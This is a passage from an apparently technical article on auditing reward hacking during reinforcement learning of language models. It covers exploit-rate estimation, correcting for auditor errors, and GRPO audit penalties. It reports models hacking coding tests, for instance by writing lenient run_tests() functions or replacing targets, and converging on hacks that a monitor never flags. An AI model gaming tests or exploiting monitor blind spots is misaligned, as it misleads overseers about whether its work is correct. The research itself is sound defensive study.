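The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of how often the studied model would exploit the flaw on its own, provided the donor has some chance of writing every opening the studied model might write. The table compares these estimates with the rates the researchers measured by running the model many times. Each copy's number marks a point in training, and higher numbers are later.

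| Saved copy | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

Early in training, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. The measured rate for the first copy is uncertain because it comes from about two exploits in some 10,000 attempts, but that uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap. Later estimates exceeded 100%, which is possible because this kind of weighted average has no upper limit.

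The early estimates failed because the donor nearly always began with talk of exploits, so it almost never produced the innocent openings that led to most early exploits. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the measured exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". In copy 15, still early in training, 62.5% of 56 exploits had no such word in their reasoning. The model had reasoned innocently and written code that happened to trigger the flaw. In copy 44, this was true of only 16.7% of 192 exploits.

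The estimator is still unbiased in theory. If the donor writes an innocent opening once in a million tries, that one try gets an enormous weight and brings the average up to the right value. But a sample of 1,000 tries will contain no such opening 99.9% of the time. The 400/100 audit has a milder form of the same weakness, and its estimate is too low about nine times in ten.

Selecting from finished outputs is safer than sampling openings from a donor model because the auditor has a complete list of outputs and sets the smallest inclusion probability. With 100 audits for 95,000 ordinary outputs, no weight can exceed 950, however poorly the signal predicts where failures are. The auditor cannot list every possible opening of a chain of reasoning, and nothing limits how far the donor's probability for an opening can fall below the studied model's. Drawing a fifth of the openings from the studied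 model would cap the weights at 5, but that fifth would find rare exploits no faster than ordinary sampling.

The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. The trend across the first few copies correctly separated the six cases in which an exploit type later exceeded a rate of 10% from the ten in which it did not. This was an easy test, since eight of those ten came from models trained on unrelated data. The training also used example solutions instead of reinforcement learning, so the method has yet to predict hacking in a real run.

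### Auditors who make mistakes

All these estimates assume that the audit verdicts are correct. Suppose auditors have a sensitivity of s and wrongly report a share a of correct outputs as failures. If the true failure rate is p, the share of audited outputs they report is

reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × a

Solving for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen formula*, which epidemiologists use to correct disease rates for imperfect tests:

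p = (reported rate − a) / (s − a)

Epidemiologists call 1 − a the *specificity*. The formula also works for any other yes-or-no verdict. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) used it to correct a model judge's count of successful repairs in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*. They trained an agent to fix C and C++ programs that didn't compile. When a patch compiled, the judge compared it with a developer's fix. By the judge's count, a new way of crediting individual steps raised the success rate on 400 test problems from 48.0% to 53.0%.

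To check the judge, the researchers took 50 accepted and 50 rejected patches from each of four versions of the agent. Two people assessed every patch without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settled their disagreements.

| | Correct according to people | Wrong according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 176 | 24 |
| Judge rejected | 16 | 184 |

The judge accepted 176 of the 192 correct patches, a sensitivity of 0.917, and rejected 184 of the 208 wrong ones, a specificity of 0.885. It therefore accepted 11.5% of wrong patches. The formula changes the two success rates to 45.5% and 51.7%, which widens the gap between them from 5.0 to 6.2 points.

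This correction has a weakness that resembles verification bias. The sensitivity and specificity in the table depend on the researchers' choice of equal numbers of accepted and rejected patches. The researchers also left out patches that didn't compile, which the judge never saw, but applied the formula to success rates that include those patches.

The stratified estimate avoids both problems. Across both versions, people found 88% of the accepted patches and 8% of the rejected ones to be correct, and the even split doesn't distort these figures. The estimate weights them by how often the judge accepted and rejected each version's patches, and counts patches that didn't compile as wrong. This gives success rates of 45.3% and 49.6%, a gap of 4.3 points. Using each version's own 100 audited patches instead of the pooled figures gives a gap of 5.3 points, with a standard error of almost 4 points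 from the audit alone. The audit is consistent with a real improvement, but it can't show whether the true gap is larger or smaller than the judge's 5.0 points.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

Each outcome made up about half of the code-repair judge's cases. When failures are rare, false alarms can make up most of the reports even if the false-alarm rate is small. The table shows random audits of the running example, assuming the auditor recognises 90% of failures.

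| Correct outputs wrongly reported as failures | Share of audits with a reported failure | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.19% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.28% | 64% |
| 1% | 1.18% | 15% |
| 10% | 10.2% | 2% |

In principle, the Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the true 0.2% from every row, but it does so by subtracting one uncertain number from another of almost the same size. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 1,500 random audits produce about 18 reports on average, of which 15 are false. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points and is negative in nearly a quarter of such audits. Replacing negative values with zero would hide the problem without making the estimate more precise.

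The auditor must also know the false-alarm rate very accurately. If the true rate is 1.2% and the auditor assumes 1%, the estimated failure rate roughly doubles. Measuring the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points would take about 40,000 outputs known to be correct. Human assessors are also unlikely to be consistent enough for that level of accuracy. In the code-repair audit, the two assessors disagreed on 28 of the 400 patches, or 7%, although both knew the build system well.

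The weights in a targeted audit magnify false alarms. In the 400/100 split, one false alarm among the ordinary outputs adds 0.95 percentage points to the estimate, as much as a real failure would. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm among the 100 ordinary outputs, but only a 10% chance that they contain a real failure. Even with a rate of 0.1%, a failure reported among the ordinary outputs is about as likely to be false as real.

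A second auditor should therefore confirm every reported failure here too, before it is counted in the estimate. If the second auditor has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are independent, the share of correct outputs wrongly counted as failures falls from 1% to 0.01%. About 94% of the counted failures are then real, compared with 15% when only one auditor checks. In an audit of 1,500 random outputs, this adds about 18 checks, or six hours of work.

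A second auditor, like a second verifier, adds more by using different evidence from the first. The best evidence about a program is an input on which it demonstrably fails, such as the 200,000 identical entries that showed the Olympiad program was slow.

The second check also misses some real failures. If each auditor independently recognises 90% of them, both recognise only 81%. Once false alarms are negligible, the Rogan–Gladen formula reduces to dividing the confirmed rate by this combined sensitivity. Where sensitivity differs between strata, for example because flagged programs are longer and harder to read, auditors should divide within each stratum before applying the weights.

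## Feeding audit verdicts back into training

So far, audits have only measured a run. If the developer also lowers the reward of every failure that auditors catch, each verdict changes the model and therefore the outputs that auditors sample at the next step. Lowering these rewards also changes which outputs are best to audit, because GRPO reinforces some failures much more strongly than others.

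### How one verdict changes a whole group

In the earlier group of eight rollouts, the two accepted ones had an advantage of +1.73 and the six rejected ones −0.58. If one of the accepted rollouts is a hack, and an auditor catches it before the update, the developer can set its reward to 0. This changes the advantage of all eight rollouts. The correct rollout's rises to +2.65, the hack's falls to −0.38, and the six that were already rejected also move to −0.38.

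If the hack had been the only accepted rollout, its advantage would have been +2.65. Removing its reward would have left eight equal rewards, so every advantage would have been zero. The audit would have stopped the algorithm from reinforcing the hack this time, but it would not have made the hack less likely in future.

How strongly GRPO reinforces a hack depends on how many other rollouts in its group the verifier accepts. If it accepts k of K rollouts, each accepted one has an advantage of

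√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k)]

This is the version that Li and colleagues use. It gives slightly smaller values than the example above because they divide by K − 1 instead of K when they calculate the standard deviation. For groups of 16, the values are:

| Accepted rollouts in the group | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each | 3.75 | 2.56 | 1.68 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0 |

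### A penalty that reverses the push

Li and colleagues write a for the reward of an accepted output and b for that of a rejected but well-formed one. In their LeetCode environment, where a program can supply its own `run_tests()`, a is 3.5 and b is 0.5. They give a caught hack a reward of 2b − a, or −2.5, which is as far below b as a is above it. They call this the *reflected penalty*. In a group with four hacks and 12 rejected programs, it has the following effect:

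| Reward for each caught hack | Advantage of the four hacks | Advantage of the 12 rejected programs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (treated as rejected) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

The size of the penalty hardly matters in this group because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Any reward clearly below 0.5 gives almost the same advantages as −2.5, and a single run with a reward of −0.25 also suppressed hacking. The size matters more in versions of the algorithm that subtract the group mean without dividing. In those versions, 2b − a is the only fixed reward that turns the push towards the hacks into an equal push away from them.

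With this penalty, auditing an all-hack group changes each hack's advantage by twice the value in the earlier table. That is about 5.1 per audit if the group has two accepted outputs and 1.1 if it has 12. Groups with few accepted outputs also tend to come from hard tasks, where a larger share of accepted outputs are wrong. Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest accepted outputs, until the budget runs out. They prove that this order leaves the least total advantage on hacks among rules that audit whole groups, select groups only by their number of accepted outputs, and use a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that an audit is never worth more in a group with more accepted outputs.

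### Tests in two environments

The LeetCode runs continued training Qwen3-4B from the point where 24.2% of its rollouts were hacks. Each step had 16 tasks with 16 rollouts each. The auditor was the problem's real test suite, and the audit budget was 33% of accepted outputs. Each audited design in the table has three runs with different seeds, and the percentages are shares of all rollouts in the last ten of 40 steps.

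| What the audits covered | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one run) | – | 53.4% |
| A third, chosen one by one at random | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% |
| A third, whole groups in random order | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% |
| A third, groups with fewest accepted outputs first | −2.5 | 0–0.2% |
| All accepted outputs | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1% |
| All accepted outputs | −2.5 | 0% |

Random audits may have failed because hacking still earned more reward on average than honestly failing the tests. If auditors catch a third of hacks, a hack earns 3.5 two thirds of the time and −2.5 otherwise, for an average of about 1.5. A program that honestly fails the tests earns 0.5.

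Auditing the lowest groups first removed hacking within about ten steps and took 1,314 to 1,385 audits per run, compared with 2,451 to 2,714 for random group order. Part of this reduction came from the budget rule, because fewer outputs are accepted once hacks disappear. On new problems, models trained with the lowest-first order hacked in at most 0.3% of their answers, compared with 49% to 62% for random order.

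The penalty for caught hacks mattered as much as the order in which groups were audited. Li and colleagues audited the eight lowest groups at every step. When caught hacks received a reward of 0.5, hacks made up 46.4% of late rollouts, slightly more than with eight random groups (42.5%). When caught hacks received −2.5, hacks made up only 0.04%. Each result comes from a single run.

Treating caught hacks as rejected didn't always work, even when the audits covered every accepted output. This may be partly because a program that solves the problem but also defines a lenient `run_tests()` passes the audit and keeps its reward, which reinforces the habit of writing tests. In the worst of the three runs, 43% of late responses still included their own tests, though only 21% were hacks. With the reflected penalty, at most 0.12% included their own tests.

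The other environment, Countdown-Code, asks a model to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model writes both a solution file and its test, and the usual hack replaces the target with the value of the model's expression. A stricter program checks the expression against the original numbers and target. Li and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-3B on 32 tasks per step, with eight rollouts per task, starting when 25.4% of rollouts were hacks. Accepted outputs earned 1.2 and rejected ones 0.2, so the reflected penalty was −0.8. The budget was 28%. In the one run with random group order, 50.1% of late rollouts were hacks, compared with 0.08% for the lowest-first order with the same seed.

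### How small the budget can be

In LeetCode, an audit budget of 10% was too small to suppress hacking. Even when the lowest groups were audited first, hacks made up 40% and 45% of late rollouts in two runs. With a 20% budget, those shares fell to 0.12% and 0.27%. Unaudited hacks still have a positive advantage in most groups, so the corrections from audits have to outweigh the reinforcement of the hacks that audits miss.

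Li and colleagues could often predict whether hacking would persist. For each design, they added up the advantages that hacks would receive at the starting point of training. A negative total predicted that hacking would disappear and a positive one that it would persist. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. The size of the total was less useful. A more elaborate selection rule made it more negative than the lowest-first order did, but ended with more hacking (47.8% compared with 31.3%) in a pilot that started later in training.

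Larger penalties were an unreliable substitute for more audits. With a 10% budget and a reward of −11.5 for caught hacks, hacking fell to 2.0% halfway through the run, then rose to 10.2% by the end and 44.9% within ten further steps. Multiplying the changes in advantage by 3.1, after dividing by the standard deviation, did suppress hacking at the 10% budget, with only 456 audits. But there was only one such run, and the researchers had calculated the 3.1 from a fully labelled set of outputs.

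### Unbiased corrections and their noise

A developer might prefer random audits that reproduce, on average, the effect of auditing everything. The same inverse weighting that corrects a failure rate can correct a reward. If auditors check each accepted output with probability p and the intended penalty reward is c, a caught hack receives

a + (c − a) / p

In Countdown-Code, this is 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28, or −5.94. A hack's reward then averages −0.8, as it would under a full audit, but individual rewards are either 1.2 or −5.94, with a standard deviation of 3.2.

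Dividing by the group's standard deviation undermines this correction. If auditors catch one hack in a group of four hacks and four rejected outputs, its very low reward inflates the standard deviation, so its advantage is only −2.42. The low reward also pulls down the mean, and the three uncaught hacks get an advantage of +0.59, compared with +0.17 for the rejected outputs. In the one run that combined this correction with the division, hacks still made up 19% of late rollouts. Li and colleagues therefore left out the division in their main test of the correction.

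Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026), in the blog post *Audit the group, not the patch*, correct the advantages instead. As Li and colleagues describe the method, auditors check a whole group with probability q, and if they do, the new advantage is

advantage without audit + (advantage after full audit − advantage without audit) / q

In the group of four hacks and four rejected outputs, a full audit would change the hacks' advantage from +0.94 to −0.94. With q = 0.28, their advantage is −5.75 if auditors check the group and +0.94 if they don't, which averages −0.94. The rejected outputs are also wrong, but they get +5.75 when auditors check the group.

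Both corrections suppressed hacking in Countdown-Code, to below 1% with corrected rewards and to between 0.35% and 2.19% with corrected advantages. But the models solved fewer new problems than those trained with the lowest-first order. They were 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points behind with corrected rewards and 8.0 to 11.5 points behind with corrected advantages, each over three seeds. Some answers had reached the length limit, but letting the models finish them hardly changed the gap.

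Both methods target the update a full audit would produce, so a full audit is a good control. Training with a full audit gave accuracy on new problems within about two points of the lowest-first order in all three seeds, so the target did not cause the loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to randomness and to how the method distributes audits. In one run, they kept the correction to the advantages but gave groups with fewer accepted outputs a higher chance of an audit. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points, to 1.2 points below the lowest-first order. They haven't identified which part of the randomness lowers accuracy.

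The evidence for this drawback comes from one environment. In LeetCode, by contrast, the corrected advantages led to about the same accuracy as the lowest-first order. But accuracy there barely changed even when hacking was widespread, so that test could easily have missed a difference.

### Two opposite orders

Sakib and colleagues recommend the opposite priority, giving more audits to groups with more accepted outputs. They worked with a fixed set of software-engineering attempts and didn't train a model. They aimed to estimate the training signal that the full test suite would give, with as little variance as possible. A group with many accepted outputs has more verdicts that an audit could overturn, so leaving its audit to chance can add a lot of noise to the estimate.

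Auditing in lowest-first order is meant to push the model away from hacks as strongly as possible with each audit. The resulting update is biased, since most groups with many accepted outputs keep their original rewards. The evidence better supports this order when a developer wants to stop a known hack from spreading. A developer who wants to know what a full audit would have taught the model has reason to follow Sakib and colleagues instead.

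However, the different aims don't fully explain the different orders. The allocation that recovered most of the lost accuracy in Countdown-Code also used weights chosen to reduce variance, and it favoured groups with *fewer* accepted outputs. Which groups add the most noise seems to depend on where the failures are and how much an audit of each group costs. A developer could check this on a small, fully labelled sample before choosing an order.

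### A correction that leaves the reward alone

Moya and colleagues propose a different use of audit verdicts, the *projected audit correction*. The verifier's reward stays as it is, and audits supply a separate term in the model update. Let g be the direction of parameter change that raises the acceptance probability fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of failures fastest. The algorithm estimates h from the failures that auditors find, each weighted by the inverse of its audit probability. It then removes the part of h that lies along g and subtracts a multiple λ of the rest:

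update = g − λ × h′, where h′ = h − (g·h / |g|²) × g

Because h′ is at right angles to g, subtracting it doesn't change the acceptance probability, for a small enough step. Accepted outputs are either correct or failures, so any probability that the correction takes from failures goes to correct outputs. The probability of failures falls if the correction outweighs the verifier's own push towards them:

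λ × |h′|² > g·h

For example, let g = (1, 0) and h = (0.5, 1). The plain update g raises the probabilities of failures and correct outputs equally, at a rate of 0.5 each. Here h′ = (0, 1), so λ must exceed 0.5 for failures to become less likely. With λ = 1, the update is (1, −1). Failures then fall at a rate of 0.5 and correct outputs rise at 1.5, while acceptance still rises at 1. With λ = 0.25, failures would still rise, but more slowly than under g.

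The theorem behind this condition assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every failure the model can produce. Partial coverage can be enough if the audited failures give a similar direction to the full set of failures. In a toy problem with a fixed set of audited outputs, the final probability of failures was high for small sets and fell to nearly zero as the set size increased.

Moya and colleagues also tested the method on their digit-replacement task, where ordinary GRPO left 2.2% of outputs correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when auditors checked every accepted output and 95.2% when they checked a quarter. Each run had only 320 rollouts, so checking a quarter took at most about 80 audits, which people could manage. But more than half of accepted outputs were failures at the start, so auditors usually found one even with only a few audits per round. At a failure rate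 of 0.2%, they would find none in nearly every round, and the estimated h would be zero.

An adapted version of the projection did badly in Countdown-Code. The original rule ruined the model within one step when Li and colleagues trained all its parameters, so they changed the projection to suit their optimizer. Hacking then rose to 64.8% of late rollouts, compared with 15.2% without the projection. They note that the reward still reinforces hacks at every step under this method. Since the theorem doesn't cover the adapted version and they ran each condition only once, the result shows mainly that the method is hard to transfer.

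### Hacks in groups that auditors skip

An audit rule based on the number of accepted outputs can become worse at finding hacks as they spread. In the LeetCode runs that treated caught hacks like any other rejected output, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 of 16 outputs accepted rose from about half to over 80%. The eight groups with the fewest accepted outputs then contained no more hacks than eight random groups.

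This can happen even if the model has no information about the audits. Suppose a hard task has two accepted rollouts, both hacks, and its group is near the top of the audit list. The mild penalty only cancels their advantage, while hacks in unaudited groups still reinforce hacking. Later, 13 of the task's 16 rollouts are hacks, and its group has moved down the list and out of the audit. The reflected penalty avoided this in the LeetCode runs because hacking collapsed within ten steps, before it could spread to such groups.

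If all 16 rollouts for a task are hacks, even auditing the whole group has no effect, because every rollout receives the same penalty and every advantage is zero. Group-relative rewards can steer the model away from the hack only if at least one rollout doesn't use it.

The lowest-first order also makes it impossible to estimate the overall failure rate from the same audits, since most groups with many accepted outputs can't be selected. Auditors would still find hacks in the lowest groups but couldn't tell that most hacks were now in other groups. A separate random sample from all accepted outputs would reveal the shift, and a developer could use those verdicts for measurement without changing any rewards.

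### If people gave the verdicts

All the audits in these experiments were automated checks that the researchers treated as reliable. At 20 minutes per audit, human auditors would need the following time for each 40-step run:

| Design | Audits | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, lowest groups first, 20% budget | about 840 | about 280 |
| LeetCode, lowest groups first, 33% budget | 1,314–1,385 | 440–460 |
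| LeetCode, random group order, 33% budget | 2,451–2,714 | 820–900 |
| Countdown-Code, every accepted output | 4,931–5,089 | 1,640–1,700 |

The verdicts would also have to arrive before each update. A 33% budget in LeetCode comes to about 35 audits per step. At 20 minutes per audit, 12 people working in parallel would take about an hour per step. Even 35 people, with one output each, would need 20 minutes per step, or about 13 hours for all 40 steps. Adding more people would not reduce that time, and the actual runs took only about two hours.

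The number of random audits needed to detect a failure is almost independent of the size of the run, but suppressing the failure through rewards seems to require auditing a certain fraction of the accepted outputs, because unaudited hacks continue to shape the model. In the running example, auditing 20% of 100,000 accepted outputs would take about 6,700 hours. A smaller fraction might be enough when only 0.2% of accepted outputs are failures, but Li and colleagues' results don't show whether it would be, because about a quarter of rollouts were already hacks at the start of all their runs.

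Auditors' mistakes would do more harm in training than in a measurement. If auditors checking random outputs in the running example had a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the developer penalised every failure they reported, about 85% of the penalties would fall on correct outputs. The lowest-first order makes each of these errors more serious. If a correct solution to a hard task is the only accepted rollout of 16, a false alarm changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75, and the model learns to avoid the one approach that worked. Having a second auditor confirm each reported failure is therefore even more important in training, and it has to happen before the update.

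Missed failures matter less if the misses are random. An auditor who overlooks 30% of every kind of hack weakens the correction, but more audits can make up for that. If the auditor never recognises a particular kind of hack, though, every example of it keeps its full reward. In the group with four hacks and 12 rejected programs, suppose the auditor can recognise only two of the hacks. The reflected penalty gives those two an advantage of −1.94, but it also raises the advantage of the two missed hacks from +1.68 to +1.94, so training reinforces them more strongly than it would without the audit.

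*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports this outcome in training runs with a monitor that flags some hacks and never flags others. When the researchers penalised the flagged hacks, the models converged to a high rate of undetectable hacking. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the researchers' alternative directs what the model learns from flagged outputs into a separate set of parameters and removes those parameters after training.

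A human audit could produce the same result even if the model didn't intend to deceive. For instance, if auditors never timed the programs, penalties would make wrong answers rarer, while programs that were correct but too slow would keep their full reward. The auditors would find fewer failures each week, whether or not the true failure rate was falling.
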